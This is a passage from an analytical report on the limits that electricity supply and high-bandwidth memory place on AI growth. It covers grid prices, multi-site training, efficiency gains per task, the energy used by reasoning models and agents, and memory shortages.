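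This may be changing. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

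AI companies could easily pay more of these costs themselves. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, about 80 times the infrastructure costs that data centres left other customers to pay in the Cornell study. Arshad reports that some states now require data centres to supply their own power. This protects other customers but leads more developers to seek turbines.

### One training run at many sites

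Companies can also look for several smaller power supplies instead of one large one. This is easy for data centers that answer users, because their distance from those users hardly matters. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

Training is harder, because all the chips work on the same set of weights. Epoch AI worked out how 23 sites in the eastern United States, along a 4,800-kilometre fibre network, could share a training run of 10 gigawatts:

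1. Every site keeps a copy of the weights and takes a share of each batch of text in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. It calculates how its share of the text would change the weights.
3. The sites send these results around the network and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same change to its copy and starts on the next batch.

The exchange in the third step has to be quick. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes about 1.8 million updates, so a run of 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds for each. If the result for each weight takes 16 bits, the sites have to send 1,152 trillion bits per update. A link that carries 6,000 trillion bits a second needs 0.19 seconds for this, and the signal's travel time adds 0.024 seconds. The exchange therefore takes less than 5 per cent of the 4.8 seconds, and would lengthen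 the run by at most five days.

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of constructing the data centres. Real networks may cost more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the founder of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, as saying that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. Even that would be about 4 per cent of the $240 billion that, going by Epoch AI's figures, the buildings and servers for the 10-gigawatt run would cost.

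*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI labs already train models across more than one data centre. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested multi-site training on a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Nobody has publicly shown that it works at anything like 10 gigawatts. More links between sites mean more things that can fail, and a future training method that needed more communication might work only at a single site. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses for as long as they can get enough power for them.

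Splitting the run doesn't reduce the electricity it needs. In Epoch AI's example, the power comes from gas plants that are idle most of the time. The one with the most spare capacity, at Rock Springs in Maryland, could supply about 800 megawatts but produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year. The grid needs the plant when local demand peaks, so the data centre next to it would have to cut its load at those times. Running the plant all year would also burn far more gas. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably won't be available and uses them to indicate how much power a region might have to spare.

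### Old reactors, small reactors and orbit

Restarting a closed nuclear plant is faster than building one, because the reactor and the grid connection are already there. In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that had closed in 2019. The reactor's owner, Constellation, planned at the time to restart it in 2028. It would produce about 835 megawatts, which is less than one of the largest AI sites needs, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to be restarted.

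Data centre operators are also looking to small modular reactors. Manufacturers would make most of the parts in a factory, which should make these reactors faster to build than conventional ones. According to the IEA, operators' conditional agreements to buy power from such projects grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in April 2026. These agreements help developers raise money, but the buyers are committed only if the projects meet conditions that are still outstanding. The National Center for Energy Analytics expects nuclear power to contribute more after 2030, so these reactors can do little for the sites that companies want to open before then.

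Data centres in orbit would need no grid, and in a suitable orbit their solar panels would be in sunlight almost all the time. Epoch AI estimates that even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds to an answer, so distance isn't a serious problem. Size is a serious problem, because panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 3.7 square kilometres to produce a gigawatt. All of that power ends up as heat, which can leave only as radiation because there is no air or water to carry it away. At around room temperature, even a perfect radiator that gives off heat on both sides would have to cover more than a square kilometre. Rockets would have to carry the panels and radiator up along with the chips. Google announced a research project on the idea in November 2025 and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. An experiment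 on that scale can't supply a meaningful share of AI's electricity before 2030.

### What the largest sites have achieved

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives November estimates of the power available to computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
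| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | – | – |

Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The ranking of the three sites is therefore uncertain, but they have clearly grown fast. Abilene had only about 300 megawatts in operation in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during the year, with Colossus 2 the fastest at 12 months. Whether they have done so depends partly on which power is counted. By November, only New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt of computing power. But Epoch AI dates the milestone by a site's total power, and its usual allowances for cooling and other overheads would put all three sites above a gigawatt.

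These times also leave out any wait before work on the site begins. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction, so a developer that waited four years for a grid connection and then built in one would appear as fast as one that never had to wait. Short building times therefore show that construction isn't the main problem, but not how long it takes to get power.

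The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If it kept growing at that rate from New Carlisle's capacity in November, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by mid-2028. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking of planned capacity, should reach 2,263 megawatts by then. The ranking includes only sites where construction has started, so a larger one could still appear. If none does, the largest site will have grown more slowly than before, though perhaps only because companies chose to spread their computing over more sites.

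### Telling a delay from a lasting cap

For the first year or two, a delay in getting power would look the same as a cap on it, because either would leave finished data centers standing empty. After that, the amount of capacity starting up each year would show which it was. Suppose developers want to start 20 gigawatts in 2027, 30 in 2028 and 40 in 2029. If everything is two years late, they start 20 gigawatts in 2029, 30 in 2030 and 40 in 2031, and the yearly amount keeps growing. Under a cap, perhaps 15 gigawatts start every year, however much developers offer to pay.

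A shortage of electricity, memory chips or money could keep additions flat for several years, so flat additions alone wouldn't show that electricity was the cause. If it were, companies would have chips in storage and finished buildings without a power connection, and they would pay unusually high prices for sites that were already connected. If chips were the cause, companies would have connected buildings without servers to put in them. And if turbine makers had unsold machines while utilities had connections to offer, the most likely explanation would be that AI companies no longer wanted to grow as fast.

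## The case that efficiency gains will outrun demand

A data centre that cuts the energy used per answer to a tenth can produce ten times as many answers with the same grid connection. If the energy per task falls faster than the number of tasks grows, AI's electricity use will stop growing, and the wait for power lines and turbines will matter much less.

The IEA finds that better software and hardware have cut the energy AI uses per task at least tenfold a year in recent years, a rate it calls unprecedented in energy history. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) cites an even larger drop at Google, which reported that the energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the 12 months to May 2025. Google's figure doesn't quite measure a fixed task, because shorter prompts or a switch to smaller models would also lower it.

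### What a tenfold gain is made of

Chips supply only a small part of a tenfold efficiency gain in one year. Over the past decade, the performance per watt of leading AI chips rose by roughly 30 to 40 per cent a year, doubling every two to two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining factor of seven or eight has to come from other sources. The IEA adds that the chip gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing.

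Better training methods supply some of that. The IEA cites research finding that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of language performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold drop each year. Training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so if developers cut both equally, the number of weights the model has to run when it answers a question falls only 1.7-fold. Multiplied by the gain from chips, that makes a gain of about 2.3-fold a year. By this rough calculation, more than a fourfold gain each year has to come from the way companies build and serve their models.

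Using lower-precision numbers is one way to save energy. A weight stored in 8 bits takes half as long to fetch from memory as one stored in 16, and recent chips can also do 8-bit arithmetic faster. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 sets of open weights on hardware ranging from a desktop chip to a server with eight H100s. In 28 comparisons of the same model at both precisions, 8 bits used 27 per cent less energy on average and changed the score by a median of 0.15 points out of 100. The saving was less than half, probably because the chip also reads caches and does other work that doesn't shrink with the weights.

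*Position* lists larger savings, from about 3.5 joules a token for a model of around 65 billion weights at 16 bits to 1.2 joules at 4 bits. Compressing the key-value cache instead brings the figure to 1.1 joules, and the paper projects 0.35 joules for both methods together. The measurements come from separate studies with different software and batch sizes, so they are weaker evidence than Yang and Armour's matched pairs.

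A mixture-of-experts model saves work by using only some of its weights for each token. Its feed-forward layers are divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights and uses about 22 billion per token. The energy doesn't necessarily fall by the same factor. Suppose a model has 128 experts and uses 8 per token. If sixteen users each generate a token, the router makes 128 choices, so each expert serves about one token on average, whereas an ordinary layer would serve all sixteen with one reading of its weights. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that routing and scattered work make these models inefficient when few people are using them, and that larger batches considerably narrow the gap with ordinary models.

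Batching saves the most energy when prompts are short. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, for ten-token answers, serving 16 requests together cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with 512-token prompts, but only 1.2-fold with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. A long prompt already keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so batching has little idle capacity to use.

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic in a different way. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, and adds one of its own. If it accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, one pass produces on average:

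(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of a = 0.8 and k = 4 drafted tokens, speculative decoding produces an average of about 3.4 tokens each time the large model's weights are read. The benefit shrinks in a large batch, where the arithmetic units are idle less often and the work done on rejected tokens is wasted. The IEA lists speculative decoding among the methods that can substantially cut energy per query but gives no separate figure for it.

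Developers can also replace a large model with a small one. In distillation, they train the small model on the large one's answers, or on the probabilities the large one assigns to each possible token. The training happens once, and every later answer takes less energy. The IEA says small specialised models increasingly match or beat older, much larger general ones, particularly on narrow tasks. It also says competition and users' expectations lead companies to offer a more capable model than a task needs.

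Yang and Armour's results suggest how much energy companies could save just by choosing better among existing models. Of the 82 configurations in their main comparison, 61 were inferior to another that scored at least as well and used no more energy. Depending on the size of the hardware, the median energy of these 61 was 2.6 to 4.8 times that of the lowest-energy alternative. In the most extreme case, Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours for an average test run, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

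### How long the rate can last

Many of these savings can be made only once. A company that has gone from 16 bits to 4 has few bits left to remove, and a batch can't grow beyond the memory available for caches. The same is true of cooling. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but going from 1.2 to the theoretical minimum of 1 would save only another 17 per cent. Operators largely determine a site's PUE when they choose its location and cooling system, so old sites will take years to catch up.

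Google reported that the median Gemini text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in 2025. If efficiency improved tenfold each year for five years, a prompt and its answer would use less than 0.009 joules. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that a model with only 1.7 billion weights uses about 0.012 joules for a single token under the best conditions they considered. Tenfold yearly gains can therefore hardly last until 2030 with anything like today's chips and models, although a few more years of slower gains would still make a large difference.

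The chip trend alone would improve performance per watt about 3.7- to 5.4-fold in five years. This is the safer part of the forecast, but it applies only to new chips, and companies also keep older ones running.

### What one answer takes

Published figures for a single answer differ in what they include:

| Answer | Watt-hours | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google, 2025) | 0.24 | Chips, host computers, idle capacity and data-centre overhead |
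| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI, 2025) | 0.34 | No breakdown given |
| Median query to a model with over 200 billion weights (Microsoft Research) | 0.34 | Estimated from server power, speed and PUE |
| Correct answer to a competition mathematics problem, from models scoring above 80 per cent (Yang and Armour) | 1.5–50 | Chips only, fully loaded |

We can learn little about long requests from Google's median, because a few very long ones hardly change it. OpenAI's average does include their effect. Neither figure shows what share of the company's electricity goes to heavy users.

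Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that total serving energy is about 1.7 times the energy used by the active chips. On that basis, the median Gemini prompt used about 0.14 watt-hours at the chips, and the mathematics answers used roughly 10 to 350 times as much. Competition problems are unusually hard, so this ratio doesn't apply to everyday questions.

Generating ordinary text takes little electricity in total. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that is an average of 35 megawatts, while OpenAI's Abilene site alone had 824 megawatts for computing in November 2026. The IEA uses higher figures, 10 billion queries a day at 1 watt-hour each, and gets about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 per cent of what data centres use. Presenting *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) in June, the agency said that data centres already use enough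 electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

People can read only so much, and once they have all the text they want, further efficiency gains would reduce the electricity used. This is a strong argument that chatbots alone won't overwhelm the grid, but AI companies are planning for much more than chat.

### Why reasoning and agents take so much more

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs in which the same model ran on the same hardware with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. Eight models scored lower with reasoning, partly because the tests limited the length of answers and the share cut off rose from 3 to 17 per cent. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for four models,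 scores on competition mathematics improved by 7 to 25 points, but energy use rose by as much as sixfold.

Long answers use more energy per token as well as more tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the SIMPLE law of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues works out as:

energy in joules = 0.0178·p + 0.0000341·n·(c + n/2) + 0.0246·n

Here p is the number of prompt tokens the chip has to process anew, c is the number of tokens in the context at the start, and n is the number the model writes. The first term is the energy for reading the prompt, the second for rereading the cache, and the third for the remaining work on each token. The cache grows as the model writes, and on average each new token comes after half of the others, which is why the formula uses n/2. The second term therefore contains n squared, so doubling the length of a very long answer nearly quadruples the energy.

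Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied the law to Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems. When the model's output grew 5.8-fold, from 2,048 to 11,896 tokens, its accuracy rose from 3 to 46 per cent and its estimated energy use rose 25-fold. Accuracy per joule was highest at about 4,000 tokens, where the model solved 14 per cent of the problems. Few users would choose that setting, because most of the answers would be wrong.

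Yang and Armour's measurements of newer models support the same conclusion. Energy per token rose two- to fivefold between the first 8,000 tokens of a very long answer and the last 8,000. The growing caches left room for fewer simultaneous answers, but the chips still drew 78 to 94 per cent of their initial power.

Agents make things worse by carrying long contexts from step to step. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite data from GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, in which the median request has a context of 68,000 tokens and the model writes 247. About 63,000 of those tokens are already in the cache from earlier steps, so the chip has to process only 5,000 new ones. An ordinary chat request in their sources has about 900 tokens and an answer of about 90. Putting both into the formula gives:

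| Request to Llama 3.1 8B | Reading the prompt | Rereading the cache | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 16 J | 3 J | 2 J | 21 J |
| Agent, most of the context cached | 89 J | 574 J | 6 J | 669 J |
| Agent, nothing cached | 1,208 J | 574 J | 6 J | 1,788 J |

With caching, one agent request uses about 32 times as much energy as one chat request. The IEA assumes an agent makes four to six requests to finish a moderate task, and five would use about 160 times as much energy as one chat request. Reasoning at each step would add to that. It is therefore plausible that, as the IEA states, agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text generation.

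The exact ratio is much less certain, because the agent figures extend the SIMPLE law to contexts about 17 times as long as the longest prompts used to derive it. The law also doesn't include batch size, mixture-of-experts models or the newer forms of attention. Since rereading the cache accounts for 86 per cent of the energy in the cached request, a model with a much smaller cache should use far less energy. If it cut the energy for rereading by nine-tenths, the request would take about 152 joules, still seven times as much as the chat request.

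Video takes more energy because the model has to produce many frames that fit together, and most systems refine the whole clip repeatedly. The IEA says that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

Agents also aren't limited by people's reading speed, as chat is, because they can keep working with nobody waiting for the result. Demand for them is still limited, because somebody has to want the work and pay for it.

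### Fifteen times as much work in a year

The simplest test of the case is:

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025. If the energy needed for a fixed task fell to a tenth over the same period, the number of such tasks must have grown fifteenfold (1.5 ÷ 0.1), more than the tenfold gain in efficiency.

This calculation assumes that efficiency improved as much across the whole industry as it did for the tasks the IEA considered, and that all the electricity went into answering requests. Some went into training, but if training's share stayed the same, the result doesn't change. If it fell from half to 40 per cent, the electricity used for answers grew 1.8-fold and the work eighteenfold. The tenfold gain is also a minimum. Google's 33-fold gain would give nearly fifty times as much work, although it would be odd to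 apply one company's result to every data centre. But many older chips and models were still running in 2025, and if the average gain was only fivefold, the work grew seven and a half times.

A single agent task can count as more than a hundred of these units, so fifteen times as much work doesn't require fifteen times as many requests. According to the IEA, major providers reported three times as many active users over roughly the same period. If that holds for the industry, the average user was getting about five times as much work from the models as the year before, which is plausible if some users moved from chat to agents.

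### When savings lead to more use

Part of this growth is probably a rebound effect. Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise its most important contracts, and the energy needed for each summary falls to a tenth. If the firm then summarises four times as many contracts, it uses 40 per cent of the original energy instead of 10 per cent, so the rebound cancels a third of the saving. If it summarises fifteen times as many, it uses 50 per cent more energy than before. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when total use rises like this despite a gain in efficiency. The IEA also applies the term to cheaper, more capable AI leading to wider use.

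But the fifteenfold growth can't all be a rebound. Models improved in 2025, and some people would have started using agents for programming even if the price had stayed the same. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know how use changes when only the price changes, and they can't learn that from industry-wide figures.

Techniques that save energy also lower the price of an answer, mainly by getting more output from each chip. Electricity is such a small part of a data centre's yearly cost that halving the bill alone would barely make an answer cheaper. Batching and lower precision save far more money because they let the same chip produce more tokens. Yang and Armour found a similar imbalance on a small scale. Across four kinds of hardware producing the same output, the chips cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, while their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year.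 A buyer therefore has good reason to choose a fast chip over an energy-efficient one.

A company that is short of power has another reason to use every saving for more output. In simplified form, *Position* gives a site's output as:

tokens per second = min(K / c, P / e) × U

K is the computation the chips can do each second, and c is the computation per token. P is the power available for computing, and e is the energy per token. U is the share of this capacity the company uses. Suppose a site has 80 megawatts for computing, needs 2 joules per token and has chips that could produce 60 million tokens a second. If we ignore U, the available power limits output to 40 million tokens a second. If the energy per token halves and nothing else changes, the site can produce 60 million tokens a second with only 60 megawatts. The company will then probably install more chips to use the other 20 megawatts.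 If it does, the grid will still have to supply 80 megawatts, even though the company's power shortage has eased.

### Price per token and price per task

The IEA reports that the cost per token has fallen by orders of magnitude over the past several years. The cost of a finished task has not necessarily fallen by the same factor, because newer models use many more tokens. For example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 50,000 tokens for a task costs 5 cents. A model priced at $5 per million that uses only 2,000 tokens for the same task costs 1 cent. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a study of reasoning models in which choosing the model with the lower price per token could raise the total cost as much as 28-fold.

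Token count isn't a reliable guide to energy use either. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by tokens got the energy order wrong for 18 to 24 per cent of pairs. Two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

The price of a finished task is more informative, since it includes the extra tokens that reasoning and agents use. If companies charged steadily less to repair the same kind of software fault at the same success rate, that would suggest, but not prove, that the energy per repair was falling too, because prices also depend on chip costs, profit margins and discounts meant to win customers. Revenue gives a rough check on the whole industry. Major providers' revenue rose about fivefold while the work, counted in fixed tasks, grew about fifteenfold, so customers paid about a third as much per unit of work, while the energy per unit fell to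 a tenth. This is consistent with electricity being a small part of the price, though the revenue figure covers fewer companies than the electricity figure.

### What would show efficiency winning

If efficiency gains were outrunning demand, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres would stay flat or fall for several years, even as they completed more tasks and chips and grid connections remained available. The IEA does not expect this before 2030, since its April projection shows these data centres' electricity use tripling even with substantial efficiency gains. In its November outlook, AI-optimised sites account for about 75 per cent of the growth in data centres' electricity use, Asianet Newsable reports.

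Still, a modest change in either rate could make this forecast wrong. If electricity use triples in five years, it grows by about 25 per cent a year. If the energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, work would have to grow 12.5-fold a year to produce that increase, and if work grew only ninefold, electricity use would fall by 10 per cent. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, work would have to grow just 3.7-fold a year for electricity use to triple in five years.

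Outsiders can't yet tell which of these is closer to the truth. The IEA points out that none of the companies that have published their energy per prompt has said how it will divide its planned capacity among training, video, agents and other uses. Google and OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing each year how much energy their agents use to complete a fixed set of tasks and how many tasks those agents complete in total.

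## The case that both limits need different hardware

In almost every computer, some chips do the arithmetic and others store the data. A language model's weights and key-value cache are in the memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them again for every token the model generates. Some hardware researchers regard this separation as a common cause of both limits. It makes long memories harder to support, because each token in the context adds data to fetch, and moving the data uses a lot of electricity. In their view, better software can postpone the problem, but solving it will take machines that compute close to the data or move it more efficiently.

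The argument for different hardware is stronger for power than for memory. Such hardware could let a model reread a long context using little energy, but training the model on new material could still cause catastrophic forgetting, wherever its weights were stored.

### Processors and the memory wall

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares server hardware over 20 years. Peak computing speed rose about 60,000-fold, tripling every two years. The bandwidth of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose only about 100-fold, or 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of the links between chips rose about 30-fold, or 1.4-fold every two years.

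The term "memory wall" dates from 1995, when William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted the problem with a calculation. Suppose a processor finds 80 per cent of its data nearby and fetches the other 20 per cent from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five processor cycles, the fetches take more than one cycle per item on average, and a faster processor no longer helps.

To see how the memory wall affects language models, Gholami and colleagues used an Intel processor to run GPT-2, an early language model, and BERT-Base, a model of nearly the same size that processes a whole text at once. The two did about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to keep rereading its weights.

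High-bandwidth memory has narrowed the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but hasn't closed it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. AI uses much shorter numbers, so 64-bit speed is an imperfect measure for it, but Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep growing. One stack of HBM4, which came out in 2026, delivers up to 2,048 gigabytes a second, 16 times as much as a first-generation stack did in 2013.

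With long contexts, attention takes up most of the time needed to generate each new token. *MosaicKV* (2026) puts attention's share at 84.7 per cent with 128K tokens of context and 97.9 per cent with a million. Serving eight users of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 128K tokens of context, requires 128 gigabytes of cache, eight times the size of the model's weights.

### The energy to reread 42 gigabytes

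Few people outside the memory companies know how much energy HBM uses, because manufacturers share this data only under confidentiality agreements. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues measured it on real chips in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Across three Nvidia H200s, the memory drew an average of up to 248 watts per GPU while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second. That is about 35 per cent of the 700 watts each H200 may use, and equals 6.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit.

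Other figures are lower. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an AI processor, cites 3.44 picojoules for the same generation of memory, and *LLMET* (2026), a tool for comparing memory designs, uses values between 5.74 and 6.6. Ma and Patterson's rough figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack comes to about 3 picojoules. The figures may differ partly because they include different things. Power use also depends on the data. Olgun and colleagues found that switching all the signals on one internal set of wires raised power by 29 per cent over keeping them constant.

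Reading the 42-gigabyte cache of a 128,000-token context in Llama 3 70B takes about 2.3 joules at 6.9 picojoules a bit, and the model has to do this for every token it writes. Reading the 140 gigabytes of weights takes 7.7 joules, but 64 users served together split that, so each user's share is 0.12 joules, about one-nineteenth of the energy needed to read the cache. Sixty-four such caches would fill 2.7 terabytes, about five times what eight of the largest HBM4 stacks can hold, so the work would need several chips.

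Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, offer a check on this reasoning. They measured the energy of whole GPU boards, with the processor as well as the memory, and fitted this formula:

energy per token = c + α·W/B + β·K + P·t

In the formula, W is the size of the weights in gigabytes, B is the number of users served together, and K is the size of one user's cache. t is the time per token across all users, and c is a small constant. For Qwen2.5-7B on Nvidia's GB300, α is about 0.117 joules per gigabyte, β is 0.19 and P is 199 watts. The formula predicted average energy to within 3.73 per cent in 374 runs that Niu and colleagues had not used to fit it.

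For the Llama example, these values give 8.0 joules for the cache and 0.26 for the weights. Reading this much data at 8 terabytes a second, the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, takes 5.5 milliseconds and adds 1.1 joules. The total of about 9.4 joules is nearly four times what the memory chips use in the calculation above. The formula confirms that the private cache accounts for most of the energy, but it also suggests that about three-quarters of the total is used by the processor and the rest of the board. More efficient memory wouldn't save all of that energy. The estimate is rough, because Niu and colleagues tested models with 7 to 14 billion weights and contexts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

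Energy use depends on time as well as data movement. When Niu and colleagues left time out of the formula, the largest errors on the GB300 rose from about 2 per cent to between 28 and 35 per cent. Software can change the time a great deal. In one test on an older chip, the energy per token rose from 0.32 to 0.61 joules when the context grew from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, then only to 0.64 at 14,000. The jump came at the length where the serving software appears to switch to a slower mode. *The Cost of Context* (2026) found that, at 112,000 tokens, a serving method that stores the cache in small blocks was up to 8.9 times as energy-efficient as a standard one.

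The cache adds little to energy use in short conversations. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) lengthened the context of four small models from 128 to 1,800 tokens. The energy per generated token rose by 17 to 18 per cent in the two models whose attention heads each have their own keys and values, and by only 3 to 4 per cent in the two whose heads share them. The number of weights affected energy use much more.

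Model design also weakens the case for new hardware. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's compressed cache, the 8.0 joules would fall to about 0.02 if the formula still applied. Niu and colleagues haven't tested the formula on that kind of attention, and the model does extra work to select what it reads, so the real saving is probably smaller. But no hardware proposal for reading a cache comes close to a reduction of about 400-fold.

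### Energy for contexts, notes and weight updates

The table uses the same figures for a rough comparison of the three ways to remember, counting only the energy that the memory adds. The example is a Llama 3 70B user who has a history of 128,000 tokens and asks questions that each need a 500-token answer. The estimate for storing the history is based on H100s that draw 700 watts and run at the speed Meta achieved in training. The estimate for the answers is based on the formula of Niu and colleagues.

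| Form of memory | Storing the history once | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context, with a saved cache | 28 Wh | 1.3 Wh |
| 2,000 tokens of retrieved notes | 9 Wh | 0.16 Wh, plus the search |
| Adapter, trained in one pass | 26 Wh | 0.003 Wh |
| Adapter, with 100 times as much training | 2,600 Wh | 0.003 Wh |

Reading the whole history into the context takes about as much energy as one pass of training on it in short pieces, because comparisons between distant tokens make up about two-thirds of the computation. A model that writes notes can read the history in short pieces and avoid most of those comparisons. For each answer, it then processes the retrieved notes from scratch, which takes about an eighth of the energy of rereading the full cache.

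A long context takes much less energy to process if the provider keeps the cache. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on contexts of up to 32,672 tokens. At that length, the part of the energy that grows with the square of the context length is about 830 joules without a saved cache, while the context adds about 75 joules with one.

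Published comparisons also favour retrieval. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), the long-context method processed about 248,000 input tokens per question, compared with about 8,500 for the two retrieval methods, and cost more than ten times as much. This cost comparison covers price, not energy, and excludes the small cost of the search. *RAGO* (2025) explains why the search is usually cheap. A model with perhaps 120 million weights can index the documents, and the large model then needs a cache only for the passages it receives.

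Retrieving notes can use more energy than a long context if the search is elaborate. *Addressing the sustainable AI trilemma* (2025) measured an agent that first rewrote each question to improve the search. This took 12 to 35 times as much energy as plain retrieval and generation. Even at 12 times, the notes in the table would need 1.9 watt-hours per answer, more than the long context.

An adapter uses almost no energy per answer, so whether it is worth training depends on the number of questions. With the hundredfold training, it would break even with the long context after about 2,000 answers and with the notes after 17,000. A single user asking ten questions a day would take more than four years to reach 17,000, while a team of a hundred asking at the same rate would take 17 days, which supports Engram's decision to start with teams. But if a cache as small as DeepSeek's had the same quality,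 a saved context would need hardly more energy per answer than the adapter, and the adapter's advantage would disappear.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

AI companies can't buy as much HBM as they want, which limits both how many chips they can install and how much context each chip can hold. Samsung has already sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, and demand for HBM is about twice the supply, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian report on Samsung's October results.

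HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to connect many thin chips in each stack through thousands of vertical channels. Samsung says the next generations will have larger chips and more metal layers. As factories switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, ordinary memory becomes scarce as well. Ma and Patterson calculate that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while the price of an older kind of ordinary memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then surged in 2026.

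New memory factories take years to build. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026) reports that Samsung's next plant should start mass production in 2027 or later, and the one after that in 2028 or later. SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expects to finish a plant in February 2027. Manufacturers have also been cautious. In PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028*, a Samsung representative said the company would "minimize the risk of oversupply" and didn't want multi-year contracts. Samsung has since signed long-term agreements with ten large customers for 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity, so it now seems more confident that demand will last.

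Forecasts differ on when the memory shortage will end. The IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research told Nikkei Asia that supply and demand wouldn't return to normal until 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to TechRadar's *Supply shortage to persist through 2030*. The article points out that memory companies have an interest in talking up their future profits. Forecasts of a long shortage also encourage customers to sign long contracts.

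The most quoted figure is that supply will meet only 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027, but sources differ on what it covers. Chee applies it to memory in general, whereas Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, applies it to HBM. Both say that output needs to grow by 12 per cent a year to end the shortage and will probably grow by 7.5 per cent. After two years, output would be less than 9 per cent higher at the faster rate than at the slower one, but a supplier that meets 60 per cent of demand would have to produce two-thirds more to meet all of it. The growth rates and the 60 per cent figure therefore probably refer to different things. Samsung's sold-out production is better evidence, and it makes a shortage through 2027 very likely.

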